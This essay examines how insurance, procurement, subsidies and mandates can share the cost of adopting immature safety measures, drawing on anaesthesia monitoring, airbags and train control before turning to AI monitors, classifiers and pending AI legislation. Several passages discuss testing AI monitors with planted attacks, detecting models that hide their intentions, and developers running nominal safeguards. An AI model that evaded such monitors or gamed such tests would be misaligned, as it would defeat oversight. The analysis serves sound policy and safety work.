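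| Policy year | Multiple | Premium | Premium after 20% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cuts | 5 | $24,268 | – |
| From July 1988 | 4 | $20,210 | $16,168 |
| From July 1989 | 3.5 | $20,088 | $16,070 |
| From July 1990 | 3 | $17,219 | $13,775 |

The premium fell by 43%, even though the rate for the lowest-risk doctors rose by about 18% over the same period. At the old multiple, an anaesthetist would have paid about $28,700 in 1990. Most of the roughly $15,000 saving came from the lower multiple, while the discount was worth about $3,400.

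Insurers in other states offered similar discounts but checked different things. Alabama's gave 20% to anaesthetists who used both devices and documented it. The Texas insurer began with 6% in 1987 and raised it to 25% by 1990. Louisiana's gave 20% but stopped treating oximeters as optional. In Georgia, doctors could get 5% off for attending a seminar, which is very easy to verify but is weak evidence of what happens in the operating theatre. Several of these insurers were mutuals, owned by the doctors they insured.

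In Massachusetts the discount went to anaesthetists "promising" to use the devices, according to the APSF Newsletter's *Good News and Bad News on Safety*. The insurer could properly check whether they kept the promise only after an accident, when it had a claim to investigate. It received six claims for injuries from lack of oxygen in the second half of 1987. None involved an anaesthetist in the programme, and those named in the claims had not made full use of the devices. This means little without knowing how many anaesthetists had joined by then.

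### Whether the monitoring prevented accidents

The best evidence in favour is a 1989 study by Eichhorn, which Islam and Auerbach assess in *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, part of a review of evidence for the US government. Eichhorn found 11 major accidents caused solely by anaesthesia among more than a million patients at the Harvard hospitals between 1976 and 1988. Eight looked preventable by better monitoring. Only one of the 11 happened after the standards took effect in mid-1985.

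The difference was not statistically significant. If patient numbers were steady, about a quarter of patients had their operations after the change. Even with no improvement, there would have been about a one-in-five chance of one accident or none in that period.

Claims data look stronger. Pierce, in *Anesthesiologists' Malpractice Premiums Declining*, reports that the Massachusetts insurer had 27 major claims for lack of oxygen in the 18 months before the end of 1986 and none in 1988. Turpin puts the earlier rate at six to eight a year, less than half of Pierce's figure, so the two were probably counting different things, but the drop was large by either count. At St. Paul, a national insurer, anaesthesia still accounted for about 3.5% of claims, but its share of malpractice costs was 3.6%, compared with about 11% in an industry study from the 1970s. The typical injury had become less serious,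 as expected if monitors were catching the worst failures.

But anaesthesia was already getting safer before the ASA had any standards. Estimated American deaths from general anaesthesia had halved from about 5,000 a year in the 1970s by the time of a 1985 assessment that Islam and Auerbach cite. Pierce believed the standards and monitors deserved much of the credit, but he called the causes "hotly debated" and listed better training and better-organised departments among the other possibilities. Claims also fell in Colorado, where the insurer had guidelines but neither required them nor offered a discount for following them.

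Eichhorn treats the fall in premiums as a kind of proof, since actuaries don't lower premiums out of generosity. His own fell by 66% between 1986 and 1991. Lower premiums are good evidence that insurers expected to pay out less, but much weaker evidence about why. The Massachusetts insurer had also tentatively scheduled its cuts for 1988, 1989 and 1990 before the first took effect, so the later ones can't simply have been a response to the results.

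The strongest evidence on the other side is a randomised trial of pulse oximetry that Moller and colleagues published in 1993. They assigned 20,802 surgical patients in Denmark to be monitored with or without an oximeter during the operation and in the recovery room. Staff with oximeters diagnosed low blood oxygen 19 times as often and changed patients' care in response, for example by giving more oxygen. Yet 10% of patients with oximeters had complications after surgery, compared with 9.4% of those without, and the same number died in each group. The one clear medical benefit was that fewer patients showed signs that the heart was short of blood, 12 with oximeters compared with 26 without. Four-fifths of the anaesthetists said they felt more secure with an oximeter.

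*Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring* (Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues, 2014) reviewed five trials with 22,992 patients in total. Oximeters helped staff detect and reduce low oxygen, but there was no evidence that they changed patients' outcomes. All the trials took place in countries with good anaesthetic care, and Pedersen and colleagues thought the devices might help more elsewhere.

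The trial and the Harvard study can be reconciled because the accidents Harvard counted were too rare for the trial to detect. They happened to about 11 patients in a million, which implies about 0.1 accidents among the 10,400 or so Danish patients without oximeters. Even ten expected accidents would require around 900,000 unmonitored patients. Moller and colleagues therefore gave good evidence that oximeters don't noticeably reduce ordinary complications, but almost none about rare disasters. They also tested a single device, while the Harvard rules were largely about behaviour, such as staying in the room. The Harvard standards probably prevented some catastrophes, but nobody has measured how many.

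### Becoming standard before the benefit is proved

Islam and Auerbach write that the anaesthesia profession adopted its standards on "only speculative evidence of their benefit". It had decent reasons to do so, since the basic measures were cheap and nearly harmless, most anaesthetists already took them, and the accidents they were meant to prevent were terrible. According to a 1988 analysis, even the expensive monitors would pay for themselves. The APSF Newsletter's *Monitoring Seen Cost-Effective in Injury Prevention* says the analysis had not proved this, but argues that doctors should either act on it or disprove it.

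Disproving it soon became very hard. Once a technique is standard, a researcher can't ethically withhold it from a comparison group, and a doctor who agrees to go without it risks a lawsuit. Eichhorn says people realised in the late 1980s that no controlled trial of the standards would ever take place. The Danish trial was possible partly because it tested one device that not all hospitals there used yet. Islam and Auerbach expected that later studies could only compare one kind of monitoring with another.

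Unproven monitors can also do harm that nobody is looking for. In one study of an intensive care unit, an alarm sounded every 37 minutes, and 72% of alarms led to no change in treatment. Staff who hear that many false alarms may start to ignore them.

AI developers have an advantage here because they can run a trial on millions of requests before a safeguard becomes standard. A developer could turn on a new monitor for a random half of its customers and compare false positives, lost business and confirmed misuse between the two groups. It should do this early, because once a contract requires the monitor, or an insurer or court expects it, turning it off for a control group will look reckless. The trial won't measure the monitor's effect on catastrophes, which are too rare, as they were in Denmark.

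Detection rates are a poor substitute for evidence that a monitor reduces damage. A company selling an AI monitor could truthfully report that it flags 19 times as many suspicious actions as human reviewers do, but the Danish oximeters improved detection by about as much and made no difference to complications. A better test would plant known attacks and count how many did damage with the monitor on and off.

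### Insuring frontier AI

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sets out when insurance makes an industry safer. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the article. Insurance normally makes a company less careful because someone else pays for its accidents, an effect called moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's inspections, conditions and research more than offset this effect. Trout finds this most likely for rare catastrophes that hurt people other than the company's customers, since customers already punish companies for everyday faults.

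| Condition that helps insurers reduce harm | Frontier AI today |
|---|---|
| A few large policyholders that can supply good information | Yes |
| Large policies, so that the insurer has a lot to lose | No, not for catastrophes |
| A specialised insurer, ideally owned by its policyholders | No |
| Little competition among insurers | Only if the law or the industry creates a single insurer |
| Clear, strict and stable liability | No |
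| Slowly changing risks with a record of past losses | No |

The anaesthetists' insurers had decades of claims to study and knew which accidents they wanted to prevent. AI insurers have almost no losses to learn from, and the systems they insure change every few months. Specialised insurers have covered risks with little data before, notably in nuclear power, where they employ their own engineers and inspect plants.

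According to Trout, brokers in 2025 generally expected existing policies to cover most of the AI failures seen so far, such as false information or copyright violations. Few of those policies mentioned AI, and courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favour, so insurers had begun to write explicit exclusions. Existing policies almost certainly already excluded some of the catastrophes that frontier safeguards are meant to prevent, including warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure.

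Insurers told Trout that a few of them might offer catastrophe cover up to a few hundred million dollars, for an annual premium of about 6–10% of the maximum payout. The annual premium for cyberattack cover is typically 0.05–0.5% of the maximum payout. Trout expects no insurer to offer catastrophe cover much above $500 million.

These prices give a rough idea of what an adopter could save. Suppose a developer buys $300 million of cover at 10%, for a premium of $30 million, and the insurer offers the same 20% discount as in Massachusetts. The developer would save $6 million a year. That would pay for more than half of the classifier that costs $10 million a year to run, but only 2.5% of the $237 million version before it. An insurance discount can therefore help spread a safeguard that somebody has already made cheap, but it would hardly have mattered to the first user.

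Even this discount depends on the insurer being able to tell a good safeguard from a bad one. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, two critics of the idea, doubt that insurers can. They expect premiums to depend on things like a company's size and the sectors it sells to, judging by how insurers have handled cyber risk. A developer with an excellent monitor would then pay the same as a similar company without one. Trout accepts much of this but replies that crude premiums would still discourage companies from deploying risky systems too widely, and that insurers can refuse to cover a company that lacks some basic protection. Cyber insurers, for instance, require two-factor authentication for staff logins. This is a good answer for mature techniques, but insurers are unlikely to require a technique that only one company has tried.

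An insurer could also pay for the trial itself, but it would face the same free-rider problem as the developers. If it spends $50 million making a monitor practical, a rival that spent nothing can offer the now safer developer a lower premium. Trout therefore favours a single insurer, which would keep the benefit of its research. He proposes that the law require the few most advanced developers to carry perhaps $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and forbid them to buy it from a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Ideally, the developers would respond by forming a mutual insurer. If they didn't, the government could force insurers to provide the cover jointly, at a higher price.

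Harvard's experience gives this proposal some support, because the insurer that prompted the monitoring standards belonged to the institution it insured and covered nine hospitals. It could compare their accidents, and it kept the savings. At a premium of 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost a developer $200 million a year. A 20% discount would save it $40 million, enough to begin to influence whether it adopts even an immature technique.

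Trout also warns that a liability insurer wants fewer successful claims, and can get them either by reducing harm or by making harm harder to prove. For example, it might advise a developer to stop recording its monitor's faults. Where courts judge care by normal industry practice, a monopoly insurer may also prefer that nobody raise the standard, because one careful policyholder makes all the others easier to sue. Strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm however careful it was, would remove most of that incentive.

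A subtler problem with discounts is that careful companies are the first to apply for them. In one American study that Trout cites, safer drivers were more likely to let their car insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount, and they then became a further 30% safer. An AI insurer would need to separate these two effects before concluding that a monitor works, and would struggle to do so with half a dozen policyholders.

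### Customers who require the safeguard

Purchasing rules can change what is profitable without a new law, as the US government showed when it bought cars with airbags in the 1980s. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, applies this idea to verification, in which outsiders try to refute a lab's safety claims. Navaie argues that if buyers required evidence of verification, a lab that paid for it before its rivals did would recover its costs through sales. He cites no contract in which this has happened, and concedes that a lab competing purely on capability would still be at a disadvantage.

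Existing contracts show that buyers can impose similar conditions. US federal agencies buy cloud services through FedRAMP, a programme that requires suppliers to put specified security controls in place and usually to have an independent assessor check them. Other agencies can then rely on one agency's approval, so the supplier spreads the expense over many sales. In the private sector, Trout says, AI developers can hardly sell to large businesses without general liability and cyber insurance. Neither requirement was designed for the techniques frontier developers are now trying out. A purchasing department can check that a supplier meets either one by looking at a certificate, without understanding what the certificate covers.

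Whether a contract is worth taking depends on which traffic the safeguard has to cover. Suppose a government department offers a developer a contract that would bring in $100 million a year in profit, before the cost of the safeguard, if the developer runs a classifier that adds 23.7% to the cost of inference. If the classifier covers only the department's traffic, and that traffic takes $200 million of inference a year, the classifier costs about $47 million and the developer accepts. The department pays the developer to be the first user, and the department's staff deal with the false positives.

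Using the classifier only on the department's traffic would do little to protect the public, because the department's staff are among the people least likely to build a biological weapon. The contract would have to require the classifier on all the developer's traffic, which would cost $237 million, and the developer would turn the contract down. Procurement therefore suits safeguards that protect the buyer, such as a monitor that stops an AI agent from deleting the department's files. Getting a developer to adopt safeguards that protect other people would take many buyers asking for the same thing at once.

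A buyer must also avoid paying for safety measures that are only for show. Navaie suggests using a lottery to choose which claims outsiders will verify, and spot-checking evidence at random after approval, so that a supplier can't prepare only the parts it expects someone to inspect. A purchasing department could do the same with a monitor's logs. It shouldn't demand a technique that only one company sells unless it is ready to pay that company's price. Giving bidders extra points for the technique, instead of requiring it, would still reward the first adopter and keep other bidders in the competition.

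### Public money

Governments have so far paid mostly for research and testing. The UK AI Security Institute gives away testing software such as Inspect, and in July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million from public, private and charitable partners. The fund offered researchers grants of up to £1 million, along with up to £5 million of cloud computing from Amazon. This money is useful to a university team, but it is less than a tenth of what the 2025 classifier would cost one large developer in a year.

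Navaie proposes that funders set aside 5–10% of their safety research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent safety claims. Independent checks seem to be rare. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, he found none that cited an independent check of its main result, though ten papers read by one person are weak evidence. The grants would pay the people doing the checking, but the lab would still have to give them access and answer their questions, and it would be embarrassed if they refuted its claims.

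A subsidy for developing a tool does not reduce the cost of running it. If a government paid the full $30 million to develop the monitoring tool from the consortium example, the developer's first-year bill would fall from $95 million to $65 million. Over three years, with running costs of $60 million a year, the subsidy would cover 14% of the total cost. A developer that was avoiding the tool because of its running costs would still avoid it.

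A government that wants early adoption could pay for first use instead. If it covered half of the $237 million first-year bill for the classifier, it would spend about $118 million. Five other developers that copied the improved version a year later would save about $1.1 billion between them. These savings would justify the payment only if the first developer published enough for the others to copy, so publication should be a condition of the payment.

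As with a consortium's tester, a fixed price is better than a share of the developer's spending. The government could pay a set sum for each million requests screened, with the sum falling each year and payments ending on a set date. It would need access to the usage records and would have to test the classifier with its own attacks, because a developer could otherwise collect the payments while running a very cheap classifier that blocks nothing.

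It is harder to know what the developer would have done without the subsidy. A company that was going to adopt the classifier anyway will still take the $118 million. Free computing is a particular problem, because a developer that receives it for monitoring can move its own computers to training a more capable model. The records won't reveal the shift, since the subsidised machines will have done exactly what the grant required. A government can limit the problem by paying only for monitoring beyond what the developer did the year before, but a developer that started early would then get less than one that had waited for the subsidy.

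## Requiring everyone to adopt

A developer that expects a subsidy for first use has a reason to wait for it. A law that makes every developer adopt a safeguard by the same date removes much of the benefit of waiting. In the example of developers A and B, neither could then win the other's customers by going without the safeguard, and each would be $30 million a year better off. B would have to comply even if it placed no value on the safeguard. A's conditional promise could not get B to adopt in that case.

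The burden still wouldn't fall equally. If a law required biological weapons classifiers, an early adopter that had cut its overhead to 1% would pay $40 million a year less than a rival still at 5%, which would partly reward it for going first. Small developers would fare worst. The monitoring tool in the consortium example cost $35 million to develop and fit, which is 3.5% of a $1 billion computing budget but 70% of a $50 million one.

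A law can also keep an immature technique in use after a better one exists. If legislators had required the two separate classifiers of 2025, Anthropic's cheaper 2026 design would have been illegal. Waiting two years for an amendment would have cost a developer that spends $1 billion a year on inference about $454 million, with no benefit to the public.

### Choices in writing a mandate

Legislators can reduce this danger with a performance standard, which sets the required result and leaves the method open. Such a standard might require developers to stop 95% of unseen attacks while refusing no more than 0.1% of ordinary requests. A design standard would instead prescribe the method, such as using two classifiers of a stated kind.

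A performance standard usually suits an immature technique better because the technique will change. But it needs a good test, and nobody has one yet for, say, spotting a model that hides its intentions. If the law rewards a high score on a poor test, developers will build for the test. Design standards make sense for simple measures that an inspector can check, such as keeping logs. A legislature that trusts neither approach can require disclosure alone. This costs little and produces evidence, but a developer can comply by disclosing that it does very little.

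A phase-in lets developers make mistakes on a small part of their business. Exemptions for small firms spare them costs they can't spread over many customers, but a small firm's model can still be dangerous. Review dates give legislators a chance to replace an outdated technique. But if the whole law expires on a set date, companies may delay investing in the hope that legislators won't renew it.

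Somebody also has to pay for audits. An auditor that a developer chooses and pays will want the developer to hire it again. A government could instead collect a levy from all developers and assign the auditors. This would cost the industry about the same and give auditors less financial reason to be lenient.

### Airbags

The US government took almost three decades to get airbags into every new car, and it tried most of these choices along the way.

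In 1969 the Department of Transportation proposed requiring airbags. By 1972 its rules required new cars built after August 1975 to protect front-seat occupants automatically, with either airbags or self-fastening belts. Until then, carmakers could instead fit an interlock, which stopped the car from starting until its occupants had buckled up, and most did so for their 1974 models. Drivers hated the interlock, and in 1974 Congress barred the department from requiring it.

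General Motors, meanwhile, was preparing for airbags. After trying them in about 1,000 Chevrolets, it offered them on its large Buicks, Oldsmobiles and Cadillacs from 1974 to 1976 for roughly $200 to $300. GM had equipped itself to build 100,000 of these cars a year but sold only about 10,000 in total. Some critics blamed GM's dealers for hardly trying to sell them. In 1976, after the deadline had already slipped by a year, Transportation Secretary William Coleman suspended the requirement because he feared that the public would reject airbags as it had rejected the interlock. GM then dropped the option, having paid to prepare for a rule that its rivals never had to meet.

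Coleman's successor brought the rule back in 1977, and the Reagan administration withdrew it in October 1981. By then carmakers planned to comply almost entirely with automatic belts, many of which owners could detach. The department's safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), argued that the rule would cost about $1 billion and might do little good. The insurer State Farm, which stood to gain from fewer injuries, sued the government.

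The Supreme Court decided *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* in June 1983. All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily, because even if detachable belts wouldn't work, it should have considered requiring airbags. The Court wrote that carmakers had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag" and lost. It ordered the agency to reconsider and give proper reasons, but it didn't order anyone to fit airbags.

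In July 1984, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued a new rule requiring carmakers to fit automatic protection in 10% of their 1987 models, 25% of 1988 models, 40% of 1989 models and all cars after that. The requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate seat belt laws first, but too few did. During the phase-in, a car with a driver's airbag counted as one and a half cars. A company that had to equip 100,000 cars could therefore comply by fitting driver's airbags in about 67,000. An AI law could copy this by letting developers cover less of their traffic at first if they try a harder, less proven safeguard.

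The department expected airbags to cost about $320 a car and automatic belts about $40, so many carmakers chose belts. The government then ordered about 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver's airbags for its own fleet, which helped create a market for airbags. Ford got a guaranteed sale and a chance to see how the airbags performed on real roads. Chrysler began fitting driver's airbags as standard in 1988, and customers came to want them. In 1991 Congress replaced the choice of method with a design standard that required driver and passenger airbags in all new cars from September 1997 and in light trucks a year later.

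### What the early airbags did to children

The 1984 rule had a deadly flaw. It required an airbag to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man when the car hit a wall at 30 miles an hour, which seemed sensible when only about 14% of Americans wore seat belts. A bag that can stop an unbelted man has to inflate very hard, and it can kill a child or a small adult sitting close to it. GM's passenger bags in the 1970s had inflated more gently in milder crashes, but most of those on the road in the early 1990s had only one setting.

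NHTSA attributed more than 290 deaths to airbags in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008. Nearly 90% of the deaths were in vehicles made before 1998. Most of the passengers killed were children, including babies in rear-facing seats. More than 80% of the victims were unbelted or improperly restrained, but the test was supposed to protect those people.

In March 1997 NHTSA allowed a milder test, and carmakers made the bags in most 1998 models considerably less forceful. The agency later found that the weaker bags protected adults about as well and reduced children's risk of death in frontal crashes by nearly half. In 1998 Congress ordered a further redesign, and starting with the 2004 model year, carmakers phased in airbags that adjust to the person in the seat.

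NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives between 1987 and 2017, or about 170 for every death it attributed to them. The comparison is rough, because the lives saved are a statistical estimate while the deaths were counted from investigated crashes. The ratio also doesn't show that early airbags mostly saved adults and made the front seat more dangerous for children.

The benefit was smaller than the government had predicted. In 1977 it expected automatic protection to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, but frontal airbags saved about 2,800 people in 2017. By then around 90% of people wore seat belts, so there were far fewer deaths left for airbags to prevent.

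| Stage | Who paid |
|---|---|
| GM's airbags, 1974–76 | GM's shareholders and about 10,000 buyers |
| Federal fleet order, mid-1980s | Taxpayers |
| Phase-in and the 1991 law | Carmakers at first, then car buyers through higher prices |
| Early designs, mostly before 1998 | More than 290 people who died, many of them children, and their families |
| Redesign, from 1997 | Carmakers and car buyers |

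A performance standard can therefore still lock in a technique if its test is out of date. An AI law that required a monitor to catch every planted attack, without counting false alarms, would produce something like the early airbag.

### Positive train control

Congress gave the railroads much less room to experiment. On 12 September 2008 a commuter train in Chatsworth, a district of Los Angeles, ran a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The driver had been texting. Five weeks later a new law required railroads to install positive train control by the end of 2015 on most main lines that carry passengers or the most toxic cargo. The system brakes a train automatically if the driver passes a stop signal or goes too fast.

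Hardly any railroad met the deadline. As it approached, railroads warned that they would stop running commuter trains and carrying some chemicals if Congress didn't change the law. Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and let railroads that had made enough progress take until the end of 2020. They finished two days before the end of 2020, on about 57,500 miles of track. Before the work was finished, trains without working systems derailed in Philadelphia in May 2015, killing eight people, and in DuPont, Washington, in December 2017, killing three.

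Stalling explains only part of the delay. American railroads run trains on each other's tracks, so a Union Pacific locomotive had to be able to process signals from BNSF's equipment. When Congress set the 2015 deadline, the big freight railroads still had to agree on common technical standards, develop a new radio through a company they owned together, and buy radio spectrum for it. In 2013 the federal communications regulator delayed thousands of radio masts while it worked out how to review their effect on historic and tribal sites.

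BNSF had been testing its own version for years and had the regulator's approval by 2007. The common freight system grew out of that design, which gave BNSF a head start. Early adopters hope for this kind of advantage, but it's hard to say whether BNSF gained more than the testing cost it.

The industry estimates that freight and passenger railroads spent around $15 billion. Freight companies paid for most of their share themselves and could pass some of it on to shippers. Public commuter lines relied on taxpayers, and the federal government provided about $3.4 billion in grants and loans. The regulator had calculated that the costs would exceed the benefits by about 20 to 1. By accident investigators' count, such a system could have prevented around 300 deaths over half a century, or about six a year. If it prevents six a year for 20 years, the railroads will have spent about $125 million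 per life, roughly ten times what the government usually considers worthwhile. That figure leaves out injuries and the small chance of a toxic leak in a city, which might justify the expense.

The exemptions were better designed than the deadline. They depended largely on what a line carried and how busy it was, so a small railroad that carried passengers on its main line could still be covered, while freight lines with little traffic were mostly exempt.

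### The AI laws already in place

No major AI law yet requires a particular immature technique in the way that Congress required airbags.

| | What developers must disclose | What else they must do | Does it require a particular safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, reports on new models, serious incidents | Follow their own framework | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Follow their own framework | No |
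| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Framework and model reports, mostly to regulators | Test models, keep risks acceptable, usually bring in outside evaluators | No, but it lists examples |

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must report incidents that pose an imminent danger to life within 24 hours. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the approach as trusting companies to choose their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. They argue that acting too early can entrench ineffective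 policies but waiting leaves society exposed, so the law should produce evidence for better rules later.

This is a sensible use of disclosure, but it does little for an early adopter. A rival can read about the new monitor and still not buy one. Adopting early may even add legal risk, because the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation of a framework. A developer that puts an immature monitor in its framework and then switches it off could face a penalty that a rival who made no such commitment would avoid. The developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It would be wise to describe a new technique as a trial from the start and state the conditions for ending it.

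New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. An earlier version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the legislature and governor removed the ban, which left the law mostly a disclosure rule. Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the RAISE Act by requiring independent audits, as IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* notes.

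The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including with simulated attacks, and to reduce serious risks. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused and has to show compliance some other way. The code lists safeguards a developer might use, such as filtering a model's inputs and outputs or keeping its reasoning readable, but leaves the choice to the developer. The European Commission has been able to fine developers under these parts of the Act since August 2026.

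The code also lets a developer rely on evidence from a similar model. If a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for one risk, the developer can skip some of the work, including outside evaluation of that risk. The reference model must normally have gone through the code's full risk assessment. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant capability tests, and the developer must not know of any difference that would make the new model more dangerous.

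In principle, this could let one developer pay for an expensive evaluation and several others reuse it. But a developer must also know a great deal about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, which it knows for its own models but almost never for a competitor's closed ones. The rule will therefore mostly save companies from repeating their own tests. If regulators want rivals to share the cost of first evaluations, they could let a company buy access to another's evidence through a trusted evaluator, with the fee going to whoever paid for the tests.

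### The bills before Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, and make them liable for up to $1 million a day for violations, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). These developers would also have to hire licensed "independent verification organizations" to audit them (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). IAPP says the audits would be twice a year and the verifiers would get a liability shield.

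The most disputed part was a three-year block on state laws about AI development. Brad Carson, head of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that it would turn the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling. The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The block is also a concern for immature techniques because it would stop states from trying different rules and copying the ones that work, much as Illinois did when it added audits to California's model.

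Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on 23 July. It divides developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who is in it | What the bill adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Reports on new models, and on critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
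| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | A public safety framework, a yearly outside audit of compliance, registration and a fee |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | A licensed verifier that reports at least every six months on whether the safeguards are adequate |

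"Adequate" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a very loose performance standard. Two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a more useful model could pass with weaker safeguards.

Supporters like the bill's looseness. Daniel King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, prefers licensed verifiers to detailed technical standards written into law, because best practice will change. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, is glad that the bill doesn't lock in one testing method. The regulator would review its minimum requirements for frameworks at least once a year, which is about how long Anthropic took to redesign its classifiers.

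The licensing rules could still favour old techniques. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it assessed turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. It can also lose its licence for using obsolete methods, but it will probably still feel safer approving a familiar safeguard than a promising new one. The bill protects verifiers from most lawsuits, but not from losing their licences. The regulator could fix this by stating that a verifier won't lose its licence over an approved trial that fails.

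The bill lets a developer pay for its yearly compliance audit as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. That prevents the most blatant corruption, but a developer can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the next year. Licensed verifiers face stricter conflict-of-interest rules and send their reports to the regulator and the developer at the same time. A very large developer must respond to recommended fixes within 14 days, but the bill mostly leaves later regulations to define when the developer must carry them out.

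The FRONTIER Act's timetable avoids the railroads' problem. Companies must hire a licensed verifier only from a year after the regulator licenses the first one that can take on a client, so the law wouldn't demand a service that nobody sells. The White House accord, by contrast, gave six companies four weeks to engage auditors. But the Act's scheme depends on a new official and a competent staff, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the law does too little to set up their office.

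The Secretary of Commerce could restrict or suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives a limit of 45 days for a provisional order and 90 days for a final one, which the Secretary can renew only with a new finding. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day for each violation. An order can also depend on specified safeguards, so the Secretary could in effect make one company adopt a particular technique without requiring it of others.

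### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's plan

Anthropic wrote its own bill, which Politico obtained and published on 16 October 2026. It would require outside evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and report imminent risks within 72 hours. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that labs could pay their evaluators if the payment didn't depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act has the same condition for compliance audits, so payment by the lab is not the main difference between the two.

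The main difference is who may evaluate. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects auditors in such a market to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The law would then leave a developer that paid for a thorough audit at the same disadvantage as any other early adopter.

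The government would also find it harder to stop a dangerous model, because the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Hashim praises the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research, which the FRONTIER Act handles less well. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws.

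On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside labs, "speed limits" on AI that improves AI, and the overall pace of frontier development. He still opposes a pause. The speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has itself adopted a 14-day wait and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

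Those two numbers are a rare measure of how much a mandate changes what a company will do. A company that proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone is willing to wait only 14 days on its own, about a fifth as long. A waiting period suits a design standard because it is easy to describe and fairly easy for an evaluator inside the company to check. It is much less certain that two or three months is long enough to find a hidden fault.

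Amodei also claims that rivals follow a good example. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If this works as well as he thinks, the talent an early adopter attracts partly makes up for the burden of going first. He has a stake in the claim, though, and he still wants legislation.

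The prospects for any of this are uncertain. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor. Unless Congress passes the FRONTIER Act by early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both houses, as Parekh notes. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

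### Do such rules protect large firms?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Regulatory capture is when an industry, or its biggest companies, bend regulation to their own advantage. The charge is that the leading developers want rules that only they can afford. They already employ safety researchers and lawyers, and some run the safeguards a law might require. OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act, which Rubio-Licht reported in September, looks suspicious for the same reason.

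The bill's sponsors reply that it leaves small firms alone. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, says in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) that it covers "only the handful of companies" developing the most advanced models. The numbers mostly support his claim. If a licensed verifier cost $10 million a year, a company that just qualifies as very large, with annual revenue of about $1.7 billion, would pay about 0.6% of its revenue. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would have to pay half, but the bill doesn't require it to hire a verifier.

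Compliance could take a larger share of revenue in the middle tier. A company with only $17 million in annual revenue could qualify as large if it spent $333 million a year developing AI. A $2 million compliance audit would cost 12% of its revenue but only 0.6% of its AI spending. This burden seems fair, since the danger depends more on what a lab is building than on how much it sells. California's revenue test, by contrast, exempts a well-funded lab with few customers from the law's main duties.

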